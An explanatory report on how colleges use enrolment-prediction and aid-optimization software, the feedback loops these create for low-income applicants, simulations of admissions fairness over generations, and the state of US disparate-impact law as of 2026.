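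According to Bleemer's 2021 paper, UC extended its guarantee to the top 9% of each high school in 2012, but every selective campus stopped giving eligible applicants an advantage. After that, students with top grades and low test scores were again less likely to get into those campuses, so a model trained on later classes would have had fewer of them to learn from.

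## Algorithms that predict enrolment and set financial aid

An offer of admission helps low-income applicants only if they can afford to accept it. Many American colleges publish a high list price, then lower it for particular students through grants and scholarships. Enrolment management includes deciding how much aid to offer each student so that the college fills its class and covers its costs. Hundreds of colleges use software for this. If the software recommends too little aid for a low-income student, the college loses that student despite having offered them a place.

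### From forecast to offer

The process has two steps, prediction and optimization. Alex Engler described it in 2021 in the Brookings Institution's *Enrollment algorithms are contributing to the crises of higher education*, drawing on vendors' documents, software training and interviews with developers.

To predict enrolment, a college or its vendor collects records of past applicants, including their grades, test scores, address, family finances, the aid they were offered and whether they enrolled. A model, usually a logistic regression, is trained on these records to estimate the chance that an admitted applicant will enrol. Because the aid offer is one of the inputs, staff can change it and see how the estimate changes.

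Many models also use signs of an applicant's interest. Element451's *Predict101 for Enrollment Management*, a vendor's guide, mentions event attendance and email clicks, and New America's *The Automation of Admissions* mentions campus tours. Not having taken a tour is weak evidence of low interest when an applicant's family can't pay for the trip.

The estimates are not very accurate for any one applicant, partly because most people apply to several colleges. They are more accurate for a large group. If 1,000 admitted applicants each have a 30% chance of enrolling, the college can plan for about 300 students without knowing which ones will come.

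In the optimization step, the college compares different ways of dividing its aid. *JANOS* (2019), a paper about software that combines the two steps, gives a simple version:

maximize Σ pᵢ(xᵢ), subject to Σ xᵢ ≤ B and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ $25,000

Here xᵢ is the scholarship offered to applicant i, and pᵢ(xᵢ) is that applicant's predicted chance of enrolling, given their SAT score, grades and scholarship. The budget B is $2,000 per applicant, so one maximum award uses up the budget for more than twelve applicants. A college that cares about revenue would instead maximize Σ pᵢ(xᵢ)(T − xᵢ), where T is its list price.

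When Engler wrote, most colleges still did this step by hand. Staff or consultants proposed a rule, such as $15,000 for the top third of applicants by grades and test scores and $5,000 for the bottom third, then ran it through the model and adjusted it. An optimization algorithm can compare thousands of such rules.

### The same award for two applicants

Suppose a college charges $30,000, can award either $5,000 or $20,000 in aid, and has admitted two applicants with equally good records. The expected net revenue from each applicant is the chance that they enrol multiplied by the price after aid.

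| | Higher-income applicant | Low-income applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of enrolling with $5,000 | 40% | 10% |
| Expected net revenue | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Chance of enrolling with $20,000 | 70% | 24% |
| Expected net revenue | $7,000 | $2,400 |

The larger award cuts the price from $25,000 to $10,000, so it raises revenue only if it makes the applicant more than 2.5 times as likely to enrol. It makes the low-income applicant 2.4 times as likely to enrol and the higher-income applicant 1.75 times as likely, so a college that maximizes revenue gives both of them $5,000. With 100 applicants of each kind, it would enrol 40 higher-income applicants and 10 low-income applicants, although it admitted everyone and offered them all the same award.

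This can reverse if the college also needs to fill seats. Giving the larger award to all 100 low-income applicants brings in 14 more students and costs $10,000 in revenue, or about $700 each, before the cost of teaching them. Doing the same for the higher-income group brings in 30 more students at a cost of $10,000 each, so the low-income group should get the money first. But if the college has a fixed budget for awards offered, as in *JANOS*, the larger offers use an extra $1.5 million of it for either group. The higher-income group then gets the money because it adds more students. The results differ because the fixed budget also has to cover awards that applicants turn down.

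The software responds to how much more aid would raise a student's chance of enrolling, so a low chance doesn't by itself lead to a small award. Engler argues that bias is likely to enter at this step. If members of a group can't afford to come without a very large award, a moderate increase will seem to have little effect on them, and the software will recommend spending the money on other people.

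Some low-income students drop out even earlier, before they apply, so an enrolment model has no record of them. According to *Free Tuition Deals Most Effective as Marketing Strategies, Research Shows* (Sanchez, 2026), Phillip Levine has warned for years that high list prices discourage low- and middle-income students from applying to colleges they could probably afford with aid.

### When a refusal becomes a forecast

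Unlike applicants a college rejects, those who refuse its offer have a recorded outcome, but the price the college set helped cause it. If the college offered $5,000 in aid and the applicant did not enrol, nobody knows whether the applicant would have enrolled with $20,000.

Suppose the invented college is wrong about the larger award, and 35% of its low-income applicants would accept it, not the predicted 24%. The award would then bring in $3,500 per applicant, $1,000 more than the smaller one. But the college offers everyone $5,000, and 10% enrol, just as the model predicted. Retraining on this result does not correct the estimate for the $20,000 award, because the college never offered it.

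Including the award as an input helps only if similar students have received different awards. *Optimizing Financial Aid Allocation to Improve Access and Affordability to Higher Education* (Phan, Wright and Decent, 2022) explains that the University of Memphis gives the same merit award to students with the same residency and academic profile. This is fair to the students, but it leaves few comparable students who faced different prices, so a model has to estimate the effect of aid partly from students who also differ in other ways.

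When an admitted student declines an offer, this can also lower the predicted chance of enrolment for later applicants from the same high school. The Memphis model includes the share of admitted students from each high school who enrolled over the previous five years, as a sign of how familiar applicants are with the university. That share must also depend on the aid the university offered. Suppose a university admits 40 students a year from a poor school and 12 of them enrol, a share of 30%. If smaller awards reduce that to 4 a year, the five-year share falls to 26% after one year and 10% after five. The model will then rate the next applicant from that school as less likely to enrol, even if their file is otherwise identical to an earlier student's.

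Engler calls this kind of feedback loop "algorithmic drift" and warns that it may lead a college to keep looking for students where it has already succeeded, but gives no example in which the effect was measured.

This loop should be easier to break than the one caused by rejection. A college could offer larger awards to a few randomly chosen applicants and learn within months whether they enrolled, whereas testing an admission decision takes years. Engler suggests a related check, in which staff set some randomly chosen awards using only their own judgment and the college compares them with the algorithm's.

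Ondrus, in *Evaluating the Impact of Entrance Awards on Yield Rates Using Machine Learning*, says that the rules that apply to the Northern Alberta Institute of Technology made it inadvisable to test the awards by withholding them from a control group. The institute instead trained a model on data from before it introduced the awards, and compared the predicted enrolment with actual enrolment. The difference measures the effect of the awards only if nothing else that influenced enrolment had changed.

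### Students who enrol and then leave

Other students accept an offer that leaves them with unmet need, the part of the cost that neither grants nor the family's expected contribution covers. They have to borrow it, earn it or go without. Software that maximizes enrolment or first-year revenue does not account for what happens to these students afterwards. Engler worries most that it finds the highest price a student will accept, which may be close to the most the family can pay. Phan and colleagues found that applicants to Memphis relied heavily on money other than federal and university aid, which may have been a burden for many of them.

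Some evidence suggests that the type of aid affects graduation. One study cited by Engler found that an extra $1,000 in merit aid raised a student's odds of graduating by around 0.9%, and that need-based aid had much larger effects. An extra $1,000 in unsubsidized loans, which build up interest during college, reduced low-income students' chance of graduating by more than 5%. If "odds" has its technical meaning, the merit-aid effect is small, since even $10,000 would raise a 60% chance of graduating only to about 62%. The loan figure is more worrying, though students who have to borrow more may also have other difficulties. Mountjoy's marginal applicants in Texas also borrowed more but were more likely to earn a degree, so a better college can be worth some extra debt.

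Leaving college without a degree is common and can be expensive. Of the students who started college in 2019, 61.1% had finished six years later, according to House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Unlocking Student Success* (2026). Engler cites federal estimates that half of those who don't finish have student debt, averaging close to $16,000. These figures don't measure how much aid software contributes to the problem.

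A college that also predicts graduation could create a second loop. Suppose its low-income students have $10,000 of unmet need and 60% of them graduate. Each further $1,000 of unmet need lowers that rate by one percentage point. To reward likely graduates, the college cuts a group's original award by $500 for every percentage point the group's predicted graduation rate falls below 70%.

| Round | Predicted graduation rate | Cut from the original award | Unmet need | Actual graduation rate |
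|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | $5,000 | $15,000 | 55% |
| 2 | 55% | $7,500 | $17,500 | 52.5% |
| 3 | 52.5% | $8,750 | $18,750 | 51.25% |
| Eventually | 50% | $10,000 | $20,000 | 50% |

By the end, the forecast is exactly right, and the students' unmet need has doubled. If the college also required a predicted rate of at least 55% for admission, it would start rejecting the whole group in round 3. It would then have no new results for these students, so the feedback loop through price would have led to the one through missing outcomes.

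This second loop is an inference. Many vendors sell software that predicts both enrolment and student success, but there seems to be no public example of a college's awards and graduation rates falling together in this way. Engler recommends that colleges estimate graduation under each aid plan before choosing one, which would at least show them how much a small award could lower a student's chance of graduating.

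### What vendors disclose

In a 2015 survey that Engler cites, more than 75% of colleges used some form of analytics for enrolment management. Engler estimated that at least 700 institutions had used vendors' algorithms, apparently by adding up the client numbers of five companies. That total would be too high if some colleges had two vendors, and it may include colleges that use the algorithms only to forecast enrolment.

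Vendors advertise that they find the "minimum amount of aid necessary" to meet a college's enrolment goals. One vendor, Othot, set its software by default to minimize scholarship aid while maintaining enrolment.

Vendors' case studies are harder to interpret. Othot credits its analytics with 173 additional first-year students at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, with no corresponding rise in scholarship aid. EAB reports a 33% rise in net tuition at Aster University, where the average discount fell from around 22% of tuition to around 16%. That change alone would raise net tuition per student by only about 8% (from 78% of the list price to 84%), so most of the gain must have come from more students or a higher list price.

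The best public evidence comes from a large public university where researchers used their own system to set scholarships. *Increasing Enrollment by Optimizing Scholarship Allocations Using Machine Learning and Genetic Algorithms* reports that yield, the share of admitted applicants who enrol, rose by 23.3%, compared with a forecast rise of 15.8%. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Cost Reduction in Public Higher Education* (2026), the researchers used data on 72,589 applicants from 2014 to 2017 to set awards for 2018, when yield rose from 12% to 14.8%. Because the comparison is with earlier years, anything else that made the university more attractive in 2018 would be credited to the software. This is a real possibility, since the gain was so far above the forecast.

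Engler notes that the new plan spent less on aid and created a scholarship tier worth only 4–8% of tuition. A simulation at Southern Illinois University Carbondale, which the university never put into practice, also recommended smaller scholarships. But the system that was used set merit awards for out-of-state students, so it provides little evidence about low-income applicants.

The more serious claims go beyond this evidence. Engler infers that the software probably reduces scholarships overall, because it helps colleges judge what each applicant will pay, and that it may contribute to debt, dropout and racial disparities. Engler acknowledges that the data needed to confirm these claims are not public. The software may also move students to colleges that offer them more aid than they would have received elsewhere.

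National prices don't suggest a general fall in aid. Private nonprofit colleges discounted their prices by more than half on average in 2024–25, Government Technology reports. *Net College Tuition Prices Keep Falling* (Palmer, 2026) reports that tuition and fees at public colleges are falling after adjusting for inflation. These averages could hide a shift of aid from poorer students to richer ones, and only records of individual awards could show whether that has happened.

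### The colleges' defence

Most colleges have no large endowment and depend on tuition. *Algorithms Are People Too*, a defence of predictive models in higher education, argues that even a small fall in enrolment can be catastrophic for such a college. If the college closes or cuts courses, its low-income students suffer too. Enrolment forecasts also help colleges plan housing and classes, a use few people would object to.

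Colleges can also argue that tuition from some students pays for aid to others. The invented college, for example, takes in an expected $300,000 more by giving its 100 higher-income applicants $5,000 each instead of $20,000. It could offer its low-income applicants the larger award for a loss of only $10,000 and still have most of the money left for teaching the extra students. I think this is the strongest part of the defence, but the college has to choose to spend the money that way, because software that maximizes revenue will not do so on its own.

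Phan and colleagues tried to build that choice into the software. Using records of 7,564 applicants admitted to Memphis, 2,340 of whom enrolled, they searched for aid plans that would improve access and affordability as well as enrolment and revenue. They found seven plans predicted to more than double access (the likelihood that students attend given their aid) for less than 7% more spending. The real effects could be quite different, because the predictions come from records in which similar students mostly got the same award. Still, the same method can serve low-income applicants if a university makes their access a goal.

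Georgia Nugent, a former president of Kenyon College and Illinois Wesleyan University, said that colleges do not simply obey the software and that her institutions rejected recommendations that conflicted with their values. Her comments appear in *Republicans Demand Information From Firms That Help Set College Prices* (2025), a New York Times report that the House Judiciary Committee posted.

### The congressional inquiry

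Congress has treated this software mainly as a competition issue. In April 2025 the Republican chairmen of the House and Senate Judiciary Committees and their antitrust subcommittees wrote to the eight Ivy League universities about possible collusion on tuition. They listed enrolment software among their concerns, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairmen Jordan, Grassley, Fitzgerald, and Lee Demand Information from Ivy League Schools* (2025).

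On October 1, 2025, the same four chairmen wrote to the College Board, which runs the SAT and licenses a tool for calculating need-based aid. They also wrote to EAB, Ruffalo Noel Levitz, Oracle and Ellucian. MLex's *US lawmakers query College Board over enrollment management software* (2025) reports that the chairmen were concerned that colleges might be using software to maximize profits or coordinate prices, aid and admissions.

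In their letter to EAB, the House and Senate Judiciary Committees (2025) argue that colleges can break antitrust law without discussing prices with each other, if they knowingly use a common pricing algorithm through another company. The committees asked EAB to explain by October 15 how each product works, what data its algorithms learn from, whether it uses applicants' income, and which colleges use it.

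The case for collusion depends largely on whether a vendor uses one college's confidential data to set prices at its competitors. It looks much weaker if each college's model is trained only on data from its own applicants. EAB advertises data on more than 350 clients, but that doesn't show how it uses the data.

Pooled data could hurt or help low-income applicants. Colleges that share a model might all make a student the same low offer, leaving the student with no better alternative. But they could also learn from the pooled data that a student who refused one college had enrolled at another with a larger award, which a single college would not know.

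The committees do not appear to have published any replies or findings by early December 2026. Five days after the letters, Encoura (2025) announced that it had acquired Ruffalo Noel Levitz, a deal presumably already under way. The House education committee did not ask about collusion in its September 2026 request to the Government Accountability Office. A separate class action accuses leading universities of agreeing on financial aid formulas. In August 2026 the universities were preparing for a trial later that year, according to Law360's *Henry et al v. Brown University et al*.

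Antitrust enforcement may do little for low-income applicants. The Century Foundation's *Lowering College Costs Requires More Federal Investment, Not Less*, testimony to the House from June 2025, warned that combining enforcement with cuts in federal support could reduce their access to college. Enforcement may also not help when a college acts alone, as the invented college did when it set its $5,000 awards using only its own data.

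## Simulations of admissions over many years

Admissions decisions also feed back through families and schools, more slowly than through a college's records and prices. Graduates tend to earn more and to know how college works, so their children get better schooling and more help with applications. Staff at the graduates' old schools also learn how to send more students to college. One year's decisions can change who applies a generation later and how strong those applicants are. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, an early paper on such effects, includes school admissions among the decisions that reshape a population, because they affect a community's level of education.

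This loop could exist even if a college knew every applicant's outcome and predicted perfectly. The loop unfolds too slowly for most studies to observe, so researchers simulate it. They specify how people change after each decision, then run the decisions many times on a computer.

### From one generation to the next

*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) uses a model simple enough to work out by hand, with two groups of equal size. The paper does not tie the groups to income, but they could stand for higher-income and low-income families. Each person is either qualified for college or not, and the college can tell which. It admits qualified people first, then gives any remaining places to unqualified people, each time at the same rate from both groups.

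A new generation then replaces the old one. Anyone who went to college has a qualified successor with probability p, even if they were unqualified when they got in. A qualified person the college rejected has a qualified successor with a much lower probability, q, and an unqualified person it rejected never has one.

If the college has room for everyone who is qualified, each group's share of qualified people follows the rule

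x′ = p × [x + (1 − x) × s]

where x is the share now, x′ is the share in the next generation, and s is the share of unqualified people the college still has room for.

Suppose p is 0.9, the college has places for 30% of the population, and 40% of higher-income people and 20% of low-income people are qualified. The qualified people fill the college exactly, so s is 0 and the next qualified shares are 36% for higher-income people and 18% for low-income people. Then 27% of the population is qualified, which leaves places for another 3% of the population, or about 4.1% of unqualified people. The next low-income share is 0.9 × (18% + 82% × 0.041), or 19.2%, and the higher-income share is 34.8%.

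The table continues the calculation. Its last two columns add a small advantage for the leading group, explained below.

| Generation | Higher-income, equal conditions | Low-income, equal conditions | Higher-income, with advantage | Low-income, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 36% | 18% | 38% | 18% |
| 5 | 32% | 22% | 37% | 19% |
| 10 | 29% | 25% | 36% | 20% |
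| 20 | 28% | 26% | 36% | 20% |
| Eventually | 27% | 27% | 35% | 20% |

Under equal conditions the gap disappears. The low-income group has more unqualified people, so it gets more of the spare places, and college helps those people as much as anyone else. From the first generation on, the rule implies

next gap = gap × p(1 − α)/(1 − αp)

where α is the share of the population the college has room for. In this example each generation removes about 14% of the gap, so halving it takes nearly five generations, or more than a century. If p were 0.98, halving it would take about 24 generations, because families who had been to college would hardly ever lose their place among the qualified. Pokharel and colleagues also find that gaps last longer when college is more effective.

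Recovery in this model depends on spare places. While there are more qualified people than places, the qualified share of each group shrinks in the same proportion, so a group with half as many qualified people as the other still has half as many. The shortage of places ends only because people the college rejects often lose their qualification and nobody gains one without college. A real selective college may turn away qualified applicants every year, in which case the gap would close only if people could become qualified in some other way.

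### A small advantage that lasts

Pokharel and colleagues then change one assumption. Members of whichever group has more qualified people get a little extra help if they don't go to college, perhaps because they know more people who can offer them a job or advice. In the table, 3% of the unqualified people whom the college rejects in that group have qualified successors, compared with none in the other group.

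That is enough to maintain a gap of 15 points permanently. The college eventually admits about 37% of the higher-income group and 23% of the low-income group in every generation, a ratio of about 0.61. Because it always treats equally qualified people alike, an audit comparing applicants with the same qualifications would find no unequal treatment.

With a large enough advantage, the trailing group eventually has no qualified people at all. Taking q as 0, Pokharel and colleagues prove that this happens when the advantage reaches

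2α(1 − p)/(1 − 2α)

When p is 0.9, the limit is 15 percentage points if there are places for 30% of the population but only 2.5 points if there are places for 10%, so a small advantage is much more damaging when places are scarce.

Gaps can open even between groups that start out equal. With 100 people in each group and places for a tenth of the population, luck alone opened a gap of around 10 points at some stage in a typical run of 100 generations. Under equal conditions, such gaps fade and new ones appear, but if the leading group gets extra help, its lead can last. The researchers accept that luck matters little in populations as large as university applicant pools. Luck is also not needed to explain gaps between income groups, which start out unequal.

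A more detailed simulation, with 500 people in each group and 500 generations, replaced the two types of people with a range of abilities. Without a group advantage, the two groups ended up with roughly equal numbers of places. With an average advantage of 0.06 times the initial standard deviation of ability, the leading group took about 60% of the places. When the advantage was 0.24 or more on the same scale, it often took over 70%. Adding places reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

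### Applicants who pay to raise their scores

In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues published a college simulation in which applicants could pay to raise their test scores, and one group had less to spend. They released it as part of a set of simulation tools that Srinivasan (2020) describes in *ML-fairness-gym*. In the simulation, paying for a higher score makes applicants look more qualified but no more likely to graduate, much like a test preparation course that teaches only the test.

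Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, altered this simulation so that spending reduced the applicants' budgets. The college made 1,000 decisions and tried to admit only people who would succeed. The results below come from this version.

| How the college decides | Average cost of getting in, advantaged group | Average cost of getting in, disadvantaged group | Capable applicants admitted, advantaged group | Capable applicants admitted, disadvantaged group |
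|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model trained for accuracy | 1.32 | 1.45 | 100% | 53% |
| Program that learns by trial and error | 1.32 | 1.83 | 100% | 22% |
| The same program, with rewards adjusted for fairness | 1.31 | 1.16 | 100% | 100% |

The disadvantaged group also started with lower test scores, so smaller budgets explain only part of the difference. The college gained little by rejecting so many capable people. Its accuracy score was about 194 with the plain trial-and-error program and 191 with the adjusted one, a difference well within the margin of error. Presumably the adjusted program admitted more people who went on to fail, and these mistakes roughly offset the plain program's rejections of capable applicants.

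The cost measure comes from *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018), which found that the gap in costs between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group widens as an institution becomes more accurate. A college that expects applicants to inflate their scores can raise its threshold to compensate. Applicants who can pay to inflate their scores will still clear it, but a capable applicant who can't may fall short.

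Another version of the adjusted program could also change how hard it was to raise a score, and it learned to make this easier for the disadvantaged group. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues compare this to subsidized education. This version did no better than the one that changed only the rewards, so in this simulation a college could have stopped rejecting capable applicants without any subsidy.

### A simulation based on Brazil's national exam

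*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, the May 2026 paper cited earlier for its result about audits of accepted people, includes a school simulation based on the ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam. Unlike in the previous college simulation, admission affects an applicant's abilities. The groups represent a trait such as race or gender, not income, and the places are in a preparatory program, not a degree course.

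In each round, a program selects students using 126 inputs for each one. It receives exam results only for the students it selects, gaining half a point for each one who passes and losing half a point for each one who fails. Being selected raises a student's chance of passing the next exam, and so does passing the current one. Every student's chance falls slightly with age.

The researchers wanted the two groups' chances of passing to differ by no more than 5 percentage points. They compared PPO, which ignores fairness, with several methods that try to reduce the gap. Their own method, SELLF, predicts the hidden results, allows for errors in those predictions, and favors selecting a wider range of people to improve them. One version of POCAR, an existing method, could see every result, which would be impossible in practice. Each method started with 1,000 points.

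| Method | Average gap in the chance of passing | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring fairness | 0.15 | 1,220 |
| ELBERT, using selected students' results | 0.18 | 1,211 |
| POCAR, using selected students' results | 0.14 | 1,203 |
| FOCOPS, using selected students' results | 0.18 | 1,162 |
| SELLF | 0.12 | 1,132 |
| SELLF, never selecting the least favored candidates | 0.14 | 1,158 |
| POCAR, seeing every result | 0.12 | 1,069 |

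No method came close to 0.05. Two of the methods meant to improve fairness did worse than the one that ignored it. The version of SELLF that never risked admitting the least favored candidates is more realistic for a school, but it did barely better than the method that ignored fairness.

Missing outcomes can't be the main reason for the failure, because the method with access to every result failed too. The researchers attribute the failure to the limited influence of selection, since students' starting points and the assumed changes in their chances largely determine who passes. In the same paper's lending simulation, fairness meant that people who would repay had the same chance of a loan in each group. SELLF had a gap of 0.03 in that simulation, compared with 0.38 for PPO. A lender can change its approval rates at once by approving different people, but it is much harder to equalize exam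 preparation through selection alone.

The disadvantaged group's chance of passing still rose over time under every method, and rose most under SELLF, so a group's chances can improve even while the gap stays well above its target.

### Fairness rules whose effects change over time

A rule that is fair each year can be unfair over several years, as Srinivasan explains with a lending example. Suppose 300 capable higher-income applicants and 100 capable low-income applicants apply to a college one year, and it admits 80% of each group. The next year, 100 capable higher-income applicants and 300 capable low-income applicants apply, and it admits 40% of each group. Over the two years, the college has admitted 70% of the capable higher-income applicants and 50% of the capable low-income ones.

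A fairness rule can also change applicants' qualifications. *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* (Montaseri and Gohari, 2024) models an institution, such as a college, whose penalty grows with the difference between two groups' selection rates. Without a penalty, the gap fades in the long run if both groups change by the same rules and anyone can move between any two levels of qualification.

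Their example shows how a penalty can prevent this. Selecting a person brings the college a gain of 2, a loss of 1 or a loss of 2. At the start, 60% of one group and 40% of the other would bring a gain, and 10% of each would bring the smaller loss. A moderate penalty makes it worthwhile to also select people from the weaker group who bring the smaller loss, but not the larger one, which cuts the gap in selection rates from 20 points to 10. But selection makes these extra people more likely to fall to the lowest level and less likely to rise to the highest. The college is then willing to take fewer people from the weaker group, and the gap widens again. A low penalty doesn't change the college's choices, so the gap fades as before. A high enough penalty keeps selection rates equal throughout.

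Montaseri and Gohari also started a simulation from the real grades of white and non-white law students, then invented random rules for how grades would change. With a moderate penalty, 7 of 20 rules led to a lasting gap larger than the initial one. With a penalty strong enough to equalize selection at first, gaps could still appear later as grades changed. But all 100 random rules led to equality when grades changed gradually and selection always improved a student's prospects.

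So the failure depends largely on selection harming some of the people selected, as the mismatch argument claims admission does. But the studies of California and Texas found that admission raised graduation rates on average. Simulations that use random rules, many of which make selection harmful, therefore probably overstate how often a fairness penalty would backfire in college admissions.

Conversely, a fairer rule can hurt an institution at first and benefit it later. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, study lenders whose customers come back for another loan. Few people apply for admission twice, but the next applicant from the same school could play the role of the returning customer.

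Suppose a college breaks even on students with a 60% chance of success and admits one such student from a poor school. If the student succeeds, the school improves and its next applicant has a 70% chance; if the student fails, the next applicant has a 50% chance, and the college can reject that applicant without losing anything. The college benefits from the good result and avoids most of the harm from the bad one, so it gains on average by admitting people at the break-even line or slightly below it. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, under conditions like these, a rule that gives little or no weight to fairness is worse after one round of changes than some rule that gives fairness more weight, which is at least as good for the institution and at least as fair. Their proof covers fairness rules that help the worse-off group without lowering anyone else's acceptance rate. A rule that also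 rejects more of the better-off group has to gain more from one group than it loses on the other. On American credit scores for Black and white borrowers, small fairness weights were poor choices.

Admissions decisions that benefit the institution can harm applicants. If success raises a person's score by 10 points and failure lowers it by 20, anyone with less than a 67% chance of success will, on average, lose points by being accepted. A college that admits everyone with at least a 60% chance would then harm some of the people it admits. An institution that cares only about accuracy may benefit when people do badly, because someone with almost no chance of success is easy to classify.

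A preference for an underrepresented group might also encourage more of its members to apply. *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement* (2024) models several colleges that choose from the same pool and slightly favor applicants from such a group. It proves that, under a condition on the groups' score distributions, both the pool and the admitted classes reach the colleges' target. The model assumes this encouragement, so the proof is not evidence that real applicants would respond this way.

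### Which assumptions matter, and the evidence for them

The simulations disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what happens to people after a decision.

| Assumption | Gaps tend to fade if | Gaps tend to last if |
|---|---|---|
| How people change | Both groups follow the same rules | The leading group gets extra help |
| Number of places | Some are left after all qualified people get in | Qualified people outnumber places |
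| Effect of admission | It helps the people admitted | It harms the weaker ones |
| Cost of raising a score | Both groups can afford it | One group cannot |

None of these simulations uses records that follow real families or schools over time to estimate how applicants change. The Brazilian one uses real data to predict who passes the exam but relies on assumptions about how selection alters later chances. In Montaseri and Gohari's simulation, only the starting grades come from real students.

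Other evidence supports some of the simulations' assumptions. Admission helped students on average in the California and Texas studies. The Top Ten Percent rule also seems to have changed who applied to UT Austin. But that effect appeared within a few years and came from information rather than family wealth, so it is not evidence of a feedback loop between generations.

The assumption that both groups follow the same rules looks doubtful for income. Low-income applicants near the Texas cutoffs gained less in later earnings than others did, and Danish students from non-academic homes are about twice as likely not to finish. Differences like these could sustain a gap even without the effects of social networks. In Pokharel and colleagues' model, if p is 0.8 for low-income students and 0.9 for others, with no other advantage, the shares of qualified people settle at about 18% and 33%.

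There is less evidence about the extra help that a leading group's members get when they don't attend college. Pokharel and colleagues cite a 2019 study which found that Black Americans had smaller job networks and were hired at lower rates. That study concerns race and employment and does not show how much such networks affect later college applications. This gap is serious because, in their model, a difference of a few percentage points determines whether inequality fades or lasts.

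Unlike the groups in these simulations, a low-income group is also one that people can leave. If a low-income student graduates and earns well, the student's children will probably apply as higher-income applicants, so the family's gain does not make the next generation of low-income applicants better prepared. A college that tracked only its admission rates by income could therefore see a lasting gap even while many families were escaping poverty. To find out whether families were moving up, researchers would need records that link applicants to their parents, as Denmark's do. They could then compare the children of people just above and just below an old admissions cutoff.

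## What the law says about unequal rejection rates and feedback loops

No U.S. federal civil rights law prohibits colleges from rejecting low-income applicants at a higher rate than others. The main statutes cover race, color, national origin, sex, disability and age, and in San Antonio v. Rodriguez (1973) the Supreme Court declined to give poor people the special constitutional protection that racial groups have. Low-income applicants can challenge an admissions model under these laws only if it also harms a protected group, and federal agencies have removed most of that option since 2025. The European Union's AI Act regulates the model itself and explicitly mentions feedback loops.

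### When a gap by income is also a gap by race

Suppose the invented college from the first section has 500 Black and 1,000 white applicants, and that half of the Black applicants and a quarter of the white ones are low-income. It admits 40% of higher-income applicants and 20% of low-income applicants, regardless of race, so it admits 30% of Black applicants and 35% of white applicants. The admission rate for low-income applicants is half the rate for higher-income applicants, but the rate for Black applicants is 86% of the rate for white applicants, which would pass the four-fifths rule of thumb.

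With these shares, the ratio by race falls below 0.8 only if the college admits low-income applicants at less than a third of the rate of others. A claim of racial disparate impact would therefore cover only very large gaps in admission rates between income groups, unless poverty were more concentrated in one racial group or the model also used proxies for race. Low-income white applicants would have no such claim, even though the model rejects them as often as other low-income applicants.

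### Disparate impact from 1971 to 2026

Disparate impact entered American law through a case about jobs. Duke Power, a North Carolina company, required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better positions. These requirements kept out far more Black workers, who had gone to worse, segregated schools. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer can't use such a requirement unless it relates to job performance, even if nobody intended to discriminate. An admissions model that rewards prior advantage closely resembles these requirements, but the case interpreted Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment. Workers can still sue on this basis, according to *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026), a guide for colleges from the law firm Nixon Peabody.

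Title VI, which bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, covers how colleges treat applicants. Federal agencies issued regulations extending it to unintended effects. If a neutral policy harmed one racial group more than others, the Education Department's Office for Civil Rights could require the college to show that the policy was necessary and that it had no less discriminatory alternative. The availability of alternatives could have been a strong argument against a model. In the New York placement trial, for example, the algorithm narrowed the racial gap among students who would do equally well, while pass rates stayed about the same.

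In Alexander v. Sandoval (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals cannot sue to enforce these regulations, so a rejected applicant could only complain to an agency. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the regulations were valid (Walsh and Sawchuk, 2026, *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules*), but said it was "beyond dispute" that Title VI itself covers only intentional discrimination.

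The 2023 ruling in Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard largely ended the use of race in admissions. It concerned disparate treatment, but the Education Department now argues that disparate-impact rules would fail the same constitutional test. In April 2025 President Trump directed agencies, through Executive Order 14281, to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as the law allowed. The order can't repeal a statute or overrule Griggs, but agencies can rewrite their own regulations, and several have done so.

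The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025) came first, in December. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) followed in June. The U.S. Department of Education's *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026), which matters most to colleges, took effect on July 24, 2026. The department's civil rights office will no longer act against a college solely because a neutral policy has unequal effects.

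When the U.S. Department of Education announced the rule, it said the old provisions let demographic data alone establish a violation and so pushed schools toward racial balancing. This overstates the old test, because a college could defend a gap by showing that its policy was necessary. The concern about incentives is more reasonable, since colleges may have thought it safer to avoid a gap than to defend one. By contrast, Ray Li of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund told Walsh and Sawchuk that even unenforced regulations had led schools to consider the effects of their policies.

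Nixon Peabody expected a court challenge, partly because the department skipped the usual period for public comment. There is no sign that anyone had filed one by early December 2026.

State civil rights laws in California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts, Rhode Island and elsewhere may still cover unequal effects. Colleges must keep their federal compliance data. Intentional discrimination remains illegal everywhere, including adopting a neutral-looking model to keep out a racial group. A college that failed to notice a model's unequal effect would probably not violate Title VI.

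### Is a preference for low-income applicants a disguised preference by race?

A college that wants to correct for prior advantage might give extra weight to low income or attendance at a poorly funded school. The Justice Department now treats some preferences of this kind as illegal racial discrimination. Its recent cases involve human readers and hand-built scales, not trained models, but a model that used income as an input would raise the same legal question.

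The medical school at the University of California, Davis, scores applicants on the Davis Scale, which combines eight measures of disadvantage, including family income and parents' education. The school considers this score alongside grades and the MCAT, the medical school admission test. In a June 2026 letter, *United States' Title VI Inquiry Findings*, the U.S. Department of Justice concluded that the scale was a proxy for race. Much of its evidence came from the school's own statements. The admissions dean had called the approach "class-based affirmative action" and said that the overlap between class and race was "how we skirted" the issue. The school also measured its success by the share of students from underrepresented minorities.

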